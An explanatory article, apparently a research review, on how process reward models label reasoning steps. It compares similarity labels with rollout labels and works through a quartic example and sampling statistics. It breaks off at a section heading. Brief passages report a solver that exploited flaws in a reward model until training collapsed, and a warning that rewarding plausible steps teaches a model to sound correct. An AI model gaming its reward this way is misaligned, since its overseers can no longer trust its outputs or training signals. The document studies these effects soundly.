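# Do rollout-based step labels spare unconventional but correct reasoning?

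## What is a step label, and how can it penalise a correct step?

A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning line by line before it gives an answer. Each line is a step, though in other tasks a step may be a paragraph or a single action by an agent that browses the web or edits code. The problem and all the steps so far make up the prefix. People who train such a model or check its work can grade the solution by its final answer or step by step. A step label is the grade on one step.

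People can write step labels by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers also compute them. A similarity label measures how closely a step matches one in a reference solution, which is a worked solution, written by a human or a model, that the grader takes to be correct. For a rollout label, a model continues from the prefix several times, and the label depends on how many of these continuations, or rollouts, reach the correct answer. A similarity label will tend to mark down an unusual step, one found in neither the reference solution nor the model's typical output, whether or not it is right, whereas a rollout label depends, in principle, only on whether the correct answer can still be reached.

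### Grading answers and grading steps

Final answers are easy to grade. Most school and competition problems have a short answer that a program can compare with the known one. The verdict can serve as a reward in training, or as data for an outcome reward model, a second model that learns to predict whether a whole solution is right. But a right answer may rest on wrong working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens by having people read the working behind correct answers to grade-school problems. One of their models was given five worked examples, then trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. About 20% of its correct answers came with at least one wrong step. This figure is rough, falling to 8% if two raters have to agree on the error and rising to 32% if one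 is enough. One of the problems describes a classroom with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model wrote several times that there were 3 boys, but still reached the correct total of 123.

A process reward model learns from step labels to score each step of a new solution, usually between 0 and 1, based on the prefix that ends with that step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of these models into two groups, getting better answers from a solver that is already trained and training the solver itself.

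The simplest way to get better answers is to sample many solutions to the same problem, score them and keep the best. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) did this for 500 held-out problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and its process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of them. It scored each solution by multiplying the step scores, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the lowest step score. With either method, one low step score can greatly reduce a solution's score. If six steps each score 0.95, the product is 0.74 and the minimum is 0.95. If one of them scores 0.1 instead, the product falls to 0.08 and the minimum to 0.1. When that step is correct but unfamiliar, a good solution can lose to a more ordinary one. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026)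 uses a variant that keeps everything before the lowest-scoring step and has the solver rewrite the rest. In that variant, an unfairly low score makes the solver discard a good step and everything that followed from it.

In reinforcement learning, the solver earns a reward for each step and gradually produces more of whatever earns reward. Wang and colleagues raised Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH this way. Bad labels probably do more lasting damage here, since a solver that loses reward whenever it tries an unusual method will learn not to try it. Overly generous labels also cause problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. When they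 trained a 7-billion-parameter solver on the scores of a process reward model that had learned from human step labels, the solver began to exploit flaws in the scoring, and training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations.

### A quartic with one root missing

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem small enough to check by hand. A polynomial p of degree 4 has 1 as its coefficient of x⁴, and three of its roots are 1, 2 and 3. The task is to find p(0) + p(4), which is 24.

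The reference step gives the unknown fourth root a name, r, and writes

p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r).

Every monic quartic with these three roots has this form, so the step is sound, meaning that it is true or justified given the problem and the steps before it. Substituting 0 into the product gives (−1)(−2)(−3)(−r) = 6r, and substituting 4 gives 3 · 2 · 1 · (4 − r) = 24 − 6r. The r terms cancel when these are added, so the sum is 24.

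A solver who knows finite differences can do without r altogether. Take any polynomial f and form f(x + 1) − f(x). The result has a degree one lower, and its leading coefficient is the old leading coefficient times the old degree. Do this four times to a monic quartic and the leading terms run x⁴, 4x³, 12x², 24x, 24, so that only the constant 4! = 24 remains. In terms of the values of p, the fourth difference at 0 is

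p(0) − 4p(1) + 6p(2) − 4p(3) + p(4) = 24.

The three middle terms vanish because 1, 2 and 3 are roots, which leaves p(0) + p(4) = 24. This step is as sound as the reference step, and arguably neater, but looks nothing like it.

Now suppose that a solver simply asserts, with no reason, that the fourth root is 4. Then p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), so p(0) = 24, p(4) = 0, and the sum is again 24. But nothing in the problem makes 4 a root. The fourth root could just as well be 0, in which case p(0) = 0 and p(4) = 24. The solver gets away with it because the sum happens to be the same for every r. (Someone who had first shown that the sum does not depend on r could then set r = 4 for convenience, and that would be fine. It is the bare assertion that is unsound.)

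### Sound, similar, or successful?

A grader might want to know whether each of these steps is sound, whether it resembles the reference, and whether it will lead to the right answer. The answer to the third question depends on which model continues from that step. The probability that a given model, continuing from a prefix, reaches the correct answer is usually called the prefix's value.

Two more steps help show how much the answers to these questions can differ. One is the reference step with a sign error, (x + 3) in place of (x − 3). The other is a plain but legitimate opening in which the solver writes p with unknown coefficients.

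| Step | Sound? | Resembles the reference step? | Leads to 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r) | yes | identical | if the algebra holds up |
| fourth difference of p equals 4! | yes | hardly at all | yes, almost at once |
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) | no | all but one character | yes |
| p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x + 3)(x − r) | no | all but one character | not unless the solver catches the slip |
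| p(x) = x⁴ + ax³ + bx² + cx + d | yes | slightly | depends on the solver |

The sign slip makes the sum 168 − 48r, which is not a number, so the two one-character errors have opposite outcomes. The opening with unknown coefficients gives three equations, one for each root, in four unknowns. A weak solver may conclude that the problem gives too little information. A stronger one will find that 4p(1) − 6p(2) + 4p(3) has the same combination of unknown coefficients as p(0) + p(4).

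Soundness and resemblance conflict on the fourth difference, and conflict in the opposite direction on the asserted root. Soundness and success also conflict on the asserted root, and can conflict on the unknown coefficients. Resemblance and success conflict on the sign slip and the fourth difference. Even the reference step does not guarantee a correct continuation. In the illustration by Wang and colleagues, one of three continuations from that step ends at 20.

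Papers on process reward models do not always separate these questions. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, which is a definition based on soundness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer is correct given the prefix, which is value. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a process reward model estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", though a step can easily be only one of these. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the name "process reward model" covers models of both kinds.

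Others insist on the difference between soundness and value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a process reward model should judge the current step, and that a model that predicts future success is a value model instead. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and so should not vary with the model that continues it. They seem to be right about soundness. Value is still useful for deciding which of two half-finished solutions deserves more computing time, but it is a poor substitute for soundness when the two disagree.

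### What human labelers had to judge

People can in principle judge directly whether a step is sound, and Lightman and colleagues had them do so for PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and labelers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative one.

Lightman and colleagues showed their labelers the correct final answer, because it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution to "avoid biasing them towards one particular path to the solution". Similarity labels raise the same worry. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution beside the model's and asked them to find the first "major mistake", defined as any step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct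 solution. That definition combines soundness and a kind of reachability in one label. The two projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how seeing a reference solution affected the verdicts.

Lightman and colleagues define the three step labels in PRM800K differently in the body of their paper and in its appendix on labelling. In the body, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution, and all other steps are negative. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first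 definition and presumably negative under the second. Lightman and colleagues got their best results in choosing among solutions when they counted neutral as positive, so the discrepancy may not have affected those results much, but it matters more to anyone who treats the labels as a record of which steps were sound.

The appendix definition also makes a sound step negative if it is hard to verify, since such a step is neither positive nor neutral. According to the instruction sheet for the second and much larger phase of labelling, checking a statement should take no more than about half a minute, and labelers should reject a step if they needed pencil and paper to confirm it or if it relied on a theorem that a quick search would not turn up. The finite-difference step would probably pass, since the identity is easy to look up. But a labeler who had never met finite differences, and who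 saw the formula with no explanation, could reject it in good faith. The rule makes sense if the aim is a model whose work people can follow, but it means that human labels can penalise an unusual correct step too.

They are not a measure of value either. The same sheet allowed labelers to approve a sensible attempt that would ultimately lead nowhere, so long as the dead end was not immediately obvious. About 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K were correct, although only 14% of the solutions ended in a correct answer. (Lightman and colleagues had deliberately picked out persuasive wrong solutions for labelling, so the second figure says little about how good the solver was.)

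Human judges also disagree with one another, most of all over the working behind a right answer. Uesato and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.915 for locating the first wrong step in their training data, after they had dropped the least consistent annotators. It was only 0.34 for deciding whether the whole working behind a correct final answer was free of error. In one of the solutions they print, an annotator marked a blank line as a mistake, though Uesato and colleagues saw no mistake there.

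## What do similarity labels do to a correct solution that differs from the reference?

The effect depends largely on where the references come from. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) took them from the solver itself. Their system, DIVERSE, has a language model write 100 solutions to each problem and uses those that end in the correct answer as references. It then labels each step in the other solutions according to whether that step matches one in any reference. These labels help train a verifier, a model that scores solutions so that better ones carry more weight in a vote on the answer.

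DIVERSE uses two rules to match a step to a reference solution. In arithmetic, a step counts as correct if the number it produces also appears as an intermediate result in a reference. In other tasks, a language-inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, checks whether any reference step has the same meaning. The first step without a match is labeled wrong, and so is every step after it. Wang and colleagues later found both matching rules less accurate than rollout labels. They state the second rule more loosely, counting a step as correct if a reference step entails it.

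In one of the problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Li and colleagues print three sampled solutions. One computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and then $18. Another subtracts in two stages, getting 13, then 9, then $18. The third correctly finds that she uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, but then multiplies 7 by 2 and answers $14. If these were the only samples, the rule would mark 3 + 4 = 7 as wrong, because neither successful solution contains a 7. But the diagram of the method includes a successful solution that goes 7, 9, 18. With that solution among the references, the rule would mark the same step as correct.

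DIVERSE accepts the steps of an unusual solution that reaches the right answer, because that solution becomes a reference. It can reject a sound step in a solution that goes wrong later, if no successful solution shares that step. It can also accept unsound steps. In the quartic problem, a solution that merely asserts the fourth root still gets the right answer, so it would become a reference, and the same assertion would then pass in other solutions. In this respect, DIVERSE's labels are closer to rollout labels than its matching rules suggest, because a step passes if it, or something like it, appears in a sampled solution that got the right answer.

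With a single written reference, the same rules would be harsher and somewhat arbitrary. The step "the fourth difference of p is 24" might pass the number check, but only because 24 is also the final answer. The inference model should also pass the step, since it follows from the reference's factorisation. But the model Li and colleagues used was trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences and would probably classify the two statements as unrelated.

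The step labels made little difference to accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, adding them changed DIVERSE's score from 30.6% to 30.9%, from 68.9% to 70.2% and from 82.3% to 81.5% with three OpenAI models. The labels had a clearer effect on style. Annotators found redundant steps in 31% of the correct solutions that the verifier chose without step labels, and in 20% of those it chose with them. A redundant step is usually sound but missing from most other solutions, so the bias against unusual steps may have helped here.

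### Rewarding the expert's next step

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference solutions from a stronger model, the expert, and uses similarity directly as a reward. It turns each expert solution of N steps into N − 1 exercises. In exercise k, the solver gets the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps, and has to write step k. The solver may first reason at any length between tags, but the reward compares only the step itself with the expert's.

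The comparison uses a standard routine from Python's difflib library. The routine finds the longest run of elements that the two steps have in common, then looks for further matches to the left and right of that run, and continues until nothing more matches. If M is the number of matched elements and T is the combined length of the two steps, the reward is

R = 2M/T.

The similarity score is 1 for identical steps and 0 for steps with nothing in common. Output in the wrong format gets −1. The solver attempts each exercise eight times, and the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. Deng and colleagues drop exercises on which the eight scores barely differ, since the solver learns almost nothing from them.

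They argue that leaving the private reasoning unscored lets the solver develop its own style of thinking while its visible steps follow the expert's strategy. *DeepTool* (2026) applies the same arrangement to models that call external tools, matching their actions to the expert's and leaving their reasoning free.

This freedom is limited. A solver may reason about the quartic using finite differences, but it earns little reward unless it then writes down the factorisation. It also cannot develop an alternative over several steps, because each exercise starts from the expert's prefix. Deng and colleagues also found that it helps to show the solver the title of the expert's next step, a short instruction such as "Isolate x". With that hint, the solver is less likely to lose reward by taking a different approach, but mostly because the hint reveals the expert's approach.

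### The quartic, scored by similarity

Suppose the reference step is "write p(x) as (x-1) (x-2) (x-3) (x-r)". It has seven elements if each word or bracketed factor counts as one. Some alternatives score as follows.

| Step | Sound? | Matched elements | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| write p(x) as (x-1) (x-2) (x-3) (x-4) | no | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| write p(x) as (x-1) (x-2) (x+3) (x-r) | no | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
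| write p(x) as (x-r) (x-1) (x-2) (x-3) | yes | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| write p(x) as x⁴+ax³+bx²+cx+d | yes | 3 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| the fourth difference of p(x) is 24 | yes | 1 | 2/14 = 0.14 |

The unsupported claim that the fourth root is 4 differs from the reference in one element, so it gets a much higher similarity score than the sound step, the fourth difference, which shares only "p(x)" with the reference. Moving (x-r) to the front lowers the score exactly as much as getting a sign wrong, although the order of the factors makes no mathematical difference.

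GRPO can turn a reward of 0.14 into a penalty because it subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven attempts score 0.86 and the eighth uses the fourth difference and scores 0.14, the eighth ends up 2.65 standard deviations below the mean and the others 0.38 above it. When one score is lower than seven equal ones, these figures are the same however large the gap is. An eighth attempt at 0.60 would also come out at −2.65, as long as the scores still varied enough for the exercise to pass the filter. A lone unusual step can therefore be penalised heavily even if it is fairly similar to the reference.

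The word lists simplify the published method. Deng and colleagues compare whole steps, which can run to several lines, and difflib compares plain strings character by character. For these short steps, difflib scores the asserted root 0.97 and the fourth difference about 0.3, so the gap is nearly as wide as with word lists. Shared notation and stock phrases might narrow the gap in longer steps.

### Problems that no attempt solves

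The best argument for a similarity reward is that it can train a solver on problems it cannot yet solve. If all eight attempts at a problem end in a wrong answer, a final-answer reward gives them the same score, and GRPO has no training signal. Similarly, rollout labels give both a sound step and a blunder zero when no continuation reaches the answer. But some failed attempts will still be closer to the expert's solution than others, and a similarity reward can rank them.

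Deng and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, which Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote as numbered steps with titles. The results are averages of seven scores on four sets of competition-level problems. The untrained model averaged 24.6. Reinforcement learning on final answers left it at 24.5, while the similarity reward raised it to 27.6, and using the similarity reward first and then final-answer rewards raised it to 28.3. Ordinary imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's text word for word, lowered the average to between 16 and 17, so the model learned much better from the similarity reward than from copying. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, improving from 16.4 to 17.7 with final-answer rewards alone and to 19.5 with both rewards in sequence.

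These gains are less reliable than they look. The seven scores printed for the similarity reward average 26.9, not the reported 27.6, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. Two of the seven come from single runs on the 30-problem AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, where the trained model solved three more problems in total than the untrained one. Those three problems account for more than half of the gain in the printed scores. The gain also depends on the filter that drops uninformative exercises. Without it, the average was 24.7, almost the same as with no training.

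Another baseline, R³, bears more directly on unusual steps. The solver starts near the end of the expert's solution and has to finish it, and the starting point then moves back towards the beginning. R³ rewards only the final answer, so the solver may finish in any way that works. It averaged 26.6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting at the expert's prefixes, which doesn't require penalizing the solver for leaving the expert's path afterwards. Deng and colleagues point out that the similarity reward did better on the harder AIME problems, but in single runs it led by only one problem in each year. Averaged over 32 runs, it led by about three percentage points on the 2024 problems and trailed slightly on the 2025 problems.

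They also applied the method to software engineering, where checking outcomes is slow because the code has to be run after every attempt. They cut 5,000 successful repair sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises, in which the solver had to match Claude's next command. The trained 7-billion-parameter model fixed 14.8% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, when told which files to edit, and 8.6% when it had to find them. Before this training, the model fixed 5.8% and 3.2%. SWE-Gym-7B, which another team had trained by imitation from the same base, fixed 8.4% and 4.2%, but it learned from different sessions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

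In the session that Deng and colleagues show, the expert looks for a class called OriginValidator and starts by listing every Python file in the repository. An agent that searched for the class by name would probably find it sooner, but its command would have little in common with the expert's. Rewarding similar commands can therefore also favour a slower route because the expert took it.

The limits Deng and colleagues list mostly concern the supply of demonstrations. The method needs good expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and it may work less well on tasks that call for "holistic intuition". The solver also has to follow instructions well enough for its attempts to earn some reward. Deng and colleagues would like to try other similarity functions, but they do not list the penalty on correct alternatives as a limit.

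### Adding references and loosening the match

An obvious remedy is to have several references and count only the closest. StepSTEM does this. It is a benchmark of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics that combine text and images, and *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces it with a warning that a single reference may unfairly penalise valid solutions with a different structure. If P is a model's solution and G₁, …, G_K are the references, its score is

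S(P) = max over k of S(G_k, P).

The score S(G_k, P) combines an in-order alignment of the steps, which may skip some of them, with a language model's judgement of how many of the reference's key points the solution covers. In a problem about two masses rotating around a point, one reference computes the angular momentum of each mass directly, while the other uses the inertia tensor. GPT-5.4, working with an image generator, computed it directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tensor. Both answered correctly, and they scored 0.65 and 0.70 against the closer reference. With only one reference, one of the two would presumably have scored much lower.

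Good alternative references are hard to find, however. Experts looked for them with suggestions from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and kept only those that were correct and substantially different. They found a second solution for 72 of the 283 problems and a third for 14. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has more than one reference solution. A correct solution that differs from every reference still scores poorly, even though it keeps the highest of its scores against them.

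StepSTEM's results show how poor similarity labels can be. The benchmark's references contain drawings as well as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could only write text. Its solutions averaged 42.9 out of 100 on the problems it answered correctly, while GPT-5.4 with the image generator averaged 68.8 on the problems it got wrong. This is partly by design, since StepSTEM is meant to test reasoning with drawings. But anyone who used these scores as step rewards would, on average, give higher rewards to wrong solutions with drawings than to correct ones in plain text.

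Even people often disagree about whether a solution takes a new route. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators judged whether two correct solutions to the same problem shared an approach. They agreed 91% of the time in intermediate algebra, but only 67% of the time in geometry and in counting and probability. Half of the pairs were meant to share an approach, so annotators who guessed would agree about half the time. It would therefore be hard to tell when a set of references covers every approach to a geometry problem.

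*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) keeps one reference but has a language model interpret it. The model reads the problem, the reference and the whole solution. For each solution step, it picks out the relevant reference steps, sentences of the problem or other solution steps, then explains whether the step is right. A step may correspond to several reference steps or to none. Rizvi and colleagues say this allows for differences in form without penalising valid alternative paths.

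That is plausible when a solution merges or splits the reference's steps. The fourth difference has no counterpart in the factorisation, though, so its label would depend on whether the language model can check the identity. If it can, the label is a direct judgement of soundness that didn't need the reference. Otherwise, the unfamiliar step may well look like an error. Rizvi and colleagues report modest gains from their labels. In a vote among 20 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, weighting the votes with a process reward model trained on the labels gave 24.1% correct answers, compared with 23.8% with an outcome reward model and 23.4% with no weighting. Those totals cover solutions of every kind, so they are weak evidence about the unusual ones.

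Similarity can also be used only to give credit, as in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the observation that a good step in a failed attempt usually gets the same negative signal as the mistake that ruined the attempt. When an agent has made several attempts at a task and at least one succeeded, the method takes the longest successful attempt as the reference. A step in a failed attempt earns a bonus if it is close in meaning to a reference step and goes further along the reference than any match already credited. Other steps earn no bonus, but no penalty either. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised the success rate from 86.7% to 93.7% on simulated household tasks and from 65.0% to 74.8% on simulated online shopping.

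An unusual step can still be at a slight disadvantage. The algorithm compares steps that different attempts took from the same state, so a bonus for one step lowers the relative score of the others. The harm is milder than with a pure similarity reward, because a successful attempt keeps its full reward for succeeding even if it doesn't match the reference.

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *SAPD* and leave the expert's next step out of the score. Their solver, like the one in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, continues recorded prefixes without carrying out the actions it writes. Each action's score is the logarithm of its probability under a teacher model minus the logarithm of its probability under the solver. Training then compares this score with the average for other attempts from the same prefix.

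Suppose the solver gives an action a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 3%. The difference in logarithms is +1.1, even though both probabilities are low. If the solver gives it 5% and the teacher 1%, the difference is −1.6. An unusual action can therefore score well if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the solver does, whether or not anyone recorded it. But a sound route scores badly if the teacher gives its actions lower probabilities than the solver does. Diao and colleagues stress that a positive score does not mean verified success.

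### Relaxing imitation when the solver can manage alone

Another approach is to vary how much the expert counts. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, do this for whole solutions rather than single steps. They start from the complaint that ordinary imitation treats one expert solution as the only target, when most problems have several good ones. In their method the solver attempts a problem K times, and ζ is the fraction of attempts that reach the correct answer. The expert's solution then gets the weight

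W = W_min + (1 − ζ)(W_max − W_min),

where W_min and W_max are fixed limits. The solver's own correct solutions join the training set, each with a fixed weight, and training divides all the weights by their sum.

In an example with K = 3 attempts, the expert's solution has a weight between 0.5 and 1.5, and each correct solution by the solver has a weight of 1. If all three attempts fail, the expert's solution is the only target. If two succeed, the expert's solution has a weight of 0.83 out of a total of 2.83, or 29%. If all three succeed, its share is 14%. A solver that already handles quartics by finite differences would then learn mostly from its own solutions, and the expert's factorisation would be one example among several.

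On six sets of mathematics problems, RASFT brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 27.7, compared with 13.5 for ordinary imitation and 25.0 for the best of three recent variants. The average fell to 25.5 when Miao and colleagues gave all solutions in the training set equal weight, and to 25.1 when they left out the solver's attempts. Both the weighting and the attempts therefore seem to help, at least for this model. With the 7-billion-parameter version, RASFT led the best variant by only 0.3 points. As the number of attempts increased, the average peaked at 29.3 with five and dropped to 26.4 with nine, possibly because the expert's share had become too small.

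Most of RASFT's improvement over ordinary imitation comes from the earlier variant it builds on, which gives less weight to words to which the solver assigns low probability. That variant alone reached 24.2. When Miao and colleagues added their method to ordinary imitation without this weighting, the average rose only from 13.5 to 14.4. The weighting also works against unusual steps, because the solver learns least from the parts of a solution it was least likely to write.

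A route that no reference contains can thus enter the training set if the solver finds it and gets the right answer. In mathematics, the check covers only the final answer, so the asserted fourth root would get in too. The relaxation also requires at least one successful attempt. When every attempt fails, the solver learns only from the expert's solution, and an unusual idea in a failed attempt gets no credit, even if it was sound.

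## How do rollouts label a step, and in what sense do they ignore the path?

In Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues label a step by its quality, which they define as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A sound idea in a failed attempt can still earn credit, because the label doesn't depend only on how that attempt ended. They took inspiration from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a position by trying out ways to continue from it.

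Their procedure needs a problem with a known answer, a solution cut into steps, and a completer, which is the language model that writes the rollouts. To label a step, they give the completer the prefix ending with that step and sample N continuations, each of which runs to a final answer. A program compares these answers with the known one. If K of them match, the two possible labels are

soft estimate = K/N,

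hard estimate = 1 if K ≥ 1, and 0 if K = 0.

In their illustration, two of the three rollouts from the factorisation reach the correct answer, 24, so the soft estimate is 2/3 and the hard estimate is 1. The solution the step came from ended at 20, so a label on the whole solution would have been 0.

Wang and colleagues then train a process reward model with a cross-entropy loss. If the steps of a solution have labels y₁, y₂, … and the model gives them scores r₁, r₂, … between 0 and 1, the loss is

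L = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)].

Only the first term counts when the label is 1, and only the second when it is 0. In both cases, the loss grows as the score moves away from the label. If similar prefixes have different labels, the score with the lowest total loss is the average label. A model trained on soft estimates therefore learns to predict a success rate.

For the published dataset, Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model, and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They sampled N = 8 rollouts per step from their completer, LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model they had fine-tuned on MetaMATH, an enlarged version of the two training sets. They trained the reward model on hard estimates, mainly for convenience,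 since it then only has to predict one of two special tokens, for "has potential" and "no potential".

### Finding the first bad step with fewer rollouts

At eight rollouts per step, labelling those 440,000 solutions would take about 21 million rollouts if each solution had six steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation with a method named OmegaPRM. The method builds on a suggestion by Lightman and colleagues that labels up to the first wrong step are enough to train a process reward model, so labelling a solution with a wrong answer only requires finding that step.

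OmegaPRM finds the error by binary search. The completer writes k rollouts from the middle of the solution. If at least one succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and looks for the error in the second half. If none succeeds, it looks in the first half. It repeats this on the remaining half until a single step is left.

In an example from Luo and colleagues, the first error is step 7. The binary search tests the prefixes ending at steps 4, 6 and 7, and finds success rates of 25%, 50% and 0%. Step 7 gets the bad label because no rollout from there succeeds. The paper uses k = 8 rollouts per prefix, so the three tests take 24 rollouts. Testing every prefix in order would take seven tests and 56 rollouts. In general, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, where M is the number of steps. For a solution with 16 steps, the length the paper aims for, that means about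 32 rollouts instead of up to 128.

OmegaPRM saves more computation by reusing its rollouts. A rollout that starts from a promising prefix and ends in a wrong answer contains an error somewhere, so the method can search it too. It gives priority to wrong rollouts from prefixes with high success rates, because these contain mistakes that the model should have been able to avoid. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labelled examples from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from testing every step, a 75-fold difference. For a solution split into 16 pieces, binary search alone would reduce the computation by a factor of about four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

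In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) refine the binary search by choosing a better starting point. In 22,000 wrong solutions, they found that the first error tends to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones. They therefore shift the first test from the midpoint by a quarter of the solution's length, towards the beginning for hard problems and towards the end for easy ones. In their example, where the error is at step 3, an ordinary binary search starts at step 5 and needs three tests, while theirs starts at step 3 and needs two. They also sample more rollouts for harder problems. They report using 64% less computation than testing steps in order, a figure that includes the saving from binary search itself.

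Luo and colleagues use binary search on the assumption that rollouts succeed before an error and fail after it, so one success clears every earlier step. As a result, a sound but unusual step can get opposite labels depending on how many steps follow it. Suppose a solver states the fourth-difference identity in step 3 without explanation, spells out in step 4 which terms vanish, and makes a slip near the end. A completer that doesn't know the identity might fail from step 3 and succeed from step 4. If the solution has eight steps, the search begins at step 4, finds a success, and clears step 3 without testing it. If it has six, the search begins at step 3, finds no success, and places the error at step 3 or earlier.

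### What the soft estimate estimates

Let the value V(h) of a prefix h be the probability that a completer C reaches the correct answer from h. C is the model together with its prompt, sampling settings and length limit, because changing any of these can change V(h).

The soft estimate is an unbiased estimate of V(h), and the proof is short. Let Xⱼ be 1 if rollout j reaches the correct answer and 0 if it does not. The expected value of Xⱼ is 1 · V(h) + 0 · (1 − V(h)) = V(h). The soft estimate is the average of X₁, …, X_N, so its expected value is

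(V(h) + … + V(h))/N = V(h).

Over many repeated labellings, the soft estimates would average out to the value. *VinePPO* (2024) uses this property in reinforcement learning, replacing a second network that learns to predict value with rollout averages. In its experiments, that network ranked candidate steps barely better than chance.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among steps, points out that the average is unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced it, and only if the proof's assumptions about the rollouts and the reward hold. For instance, a model may behave slightly differently when it is fed the text of a prefix than when it carries on from where it was. And if the answer checker rejects "twenty-four" when the known answer is 24, the average estimates the chance of a correct answer in the right format.

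Unbiased also does not mean accurate. If the rollouts are independent, the soft estimate has a standard deviation of

√(V(h)(1 − V(h))/N).

For a prefix with a value of 0.5 and N = 8 rollouts, the label's standard deviation is 0.18. About 29% of the time, the label will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning from images, uses the same kind of average and bounds its error with Hoeffding's inequality. By that inequality, 185 rollouts are enough to put the estimate within 0.1 of the value with 95% probability. Eight rollouts are far fewer, although a reward model trained on many similar prefixes can average out some of the noise.

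*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* deals with the noise by training on the count K instead of the ratio K/N. The reward model predicts a distribution over the possible values of a prefix, so its prediction can be confident or uncertain, and it is trained to favour distributions that make the observed count likely. In choosing among 16 solutions to problems with images, this method brought average gains of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over ordinary training on K/N, depending on the underlying model.

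Sun and colleagues also think K/N is too imprecise when N is small, so they weight each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how surprising its text is to the completer. This seems questionable because sampling already produces likely rollouts more often. The printed formula gives extra weight to the surprising ones, so the result is no longer an unbiased estimate of value.

The hard estimate measures something else. It is 1 unless all N rollouts fail, so its expected value is

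1 − (1 − V(h))^N.

With eight rollouts, the expected hard estimate is 0.57 for a value of 0.1, 0.90 for a value of 0.25, and 0.996 for a value of 0.5. The hard estimate is therefore more lenient than the soft one towards a step from which the completer usually fails, and it becomes more lenient as N grows, because any prefix with a value above zero will eventually produce a success.

Findings differ on whether hard or soft estimates are better for training. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between reward models trained on the two. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on soft estimates classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard estimates. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference at first, but hard estimates did much better after they removed solutions for which the rollouts and a language-model judge gave different locations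 for the error.

### Predicting success and judging correctness

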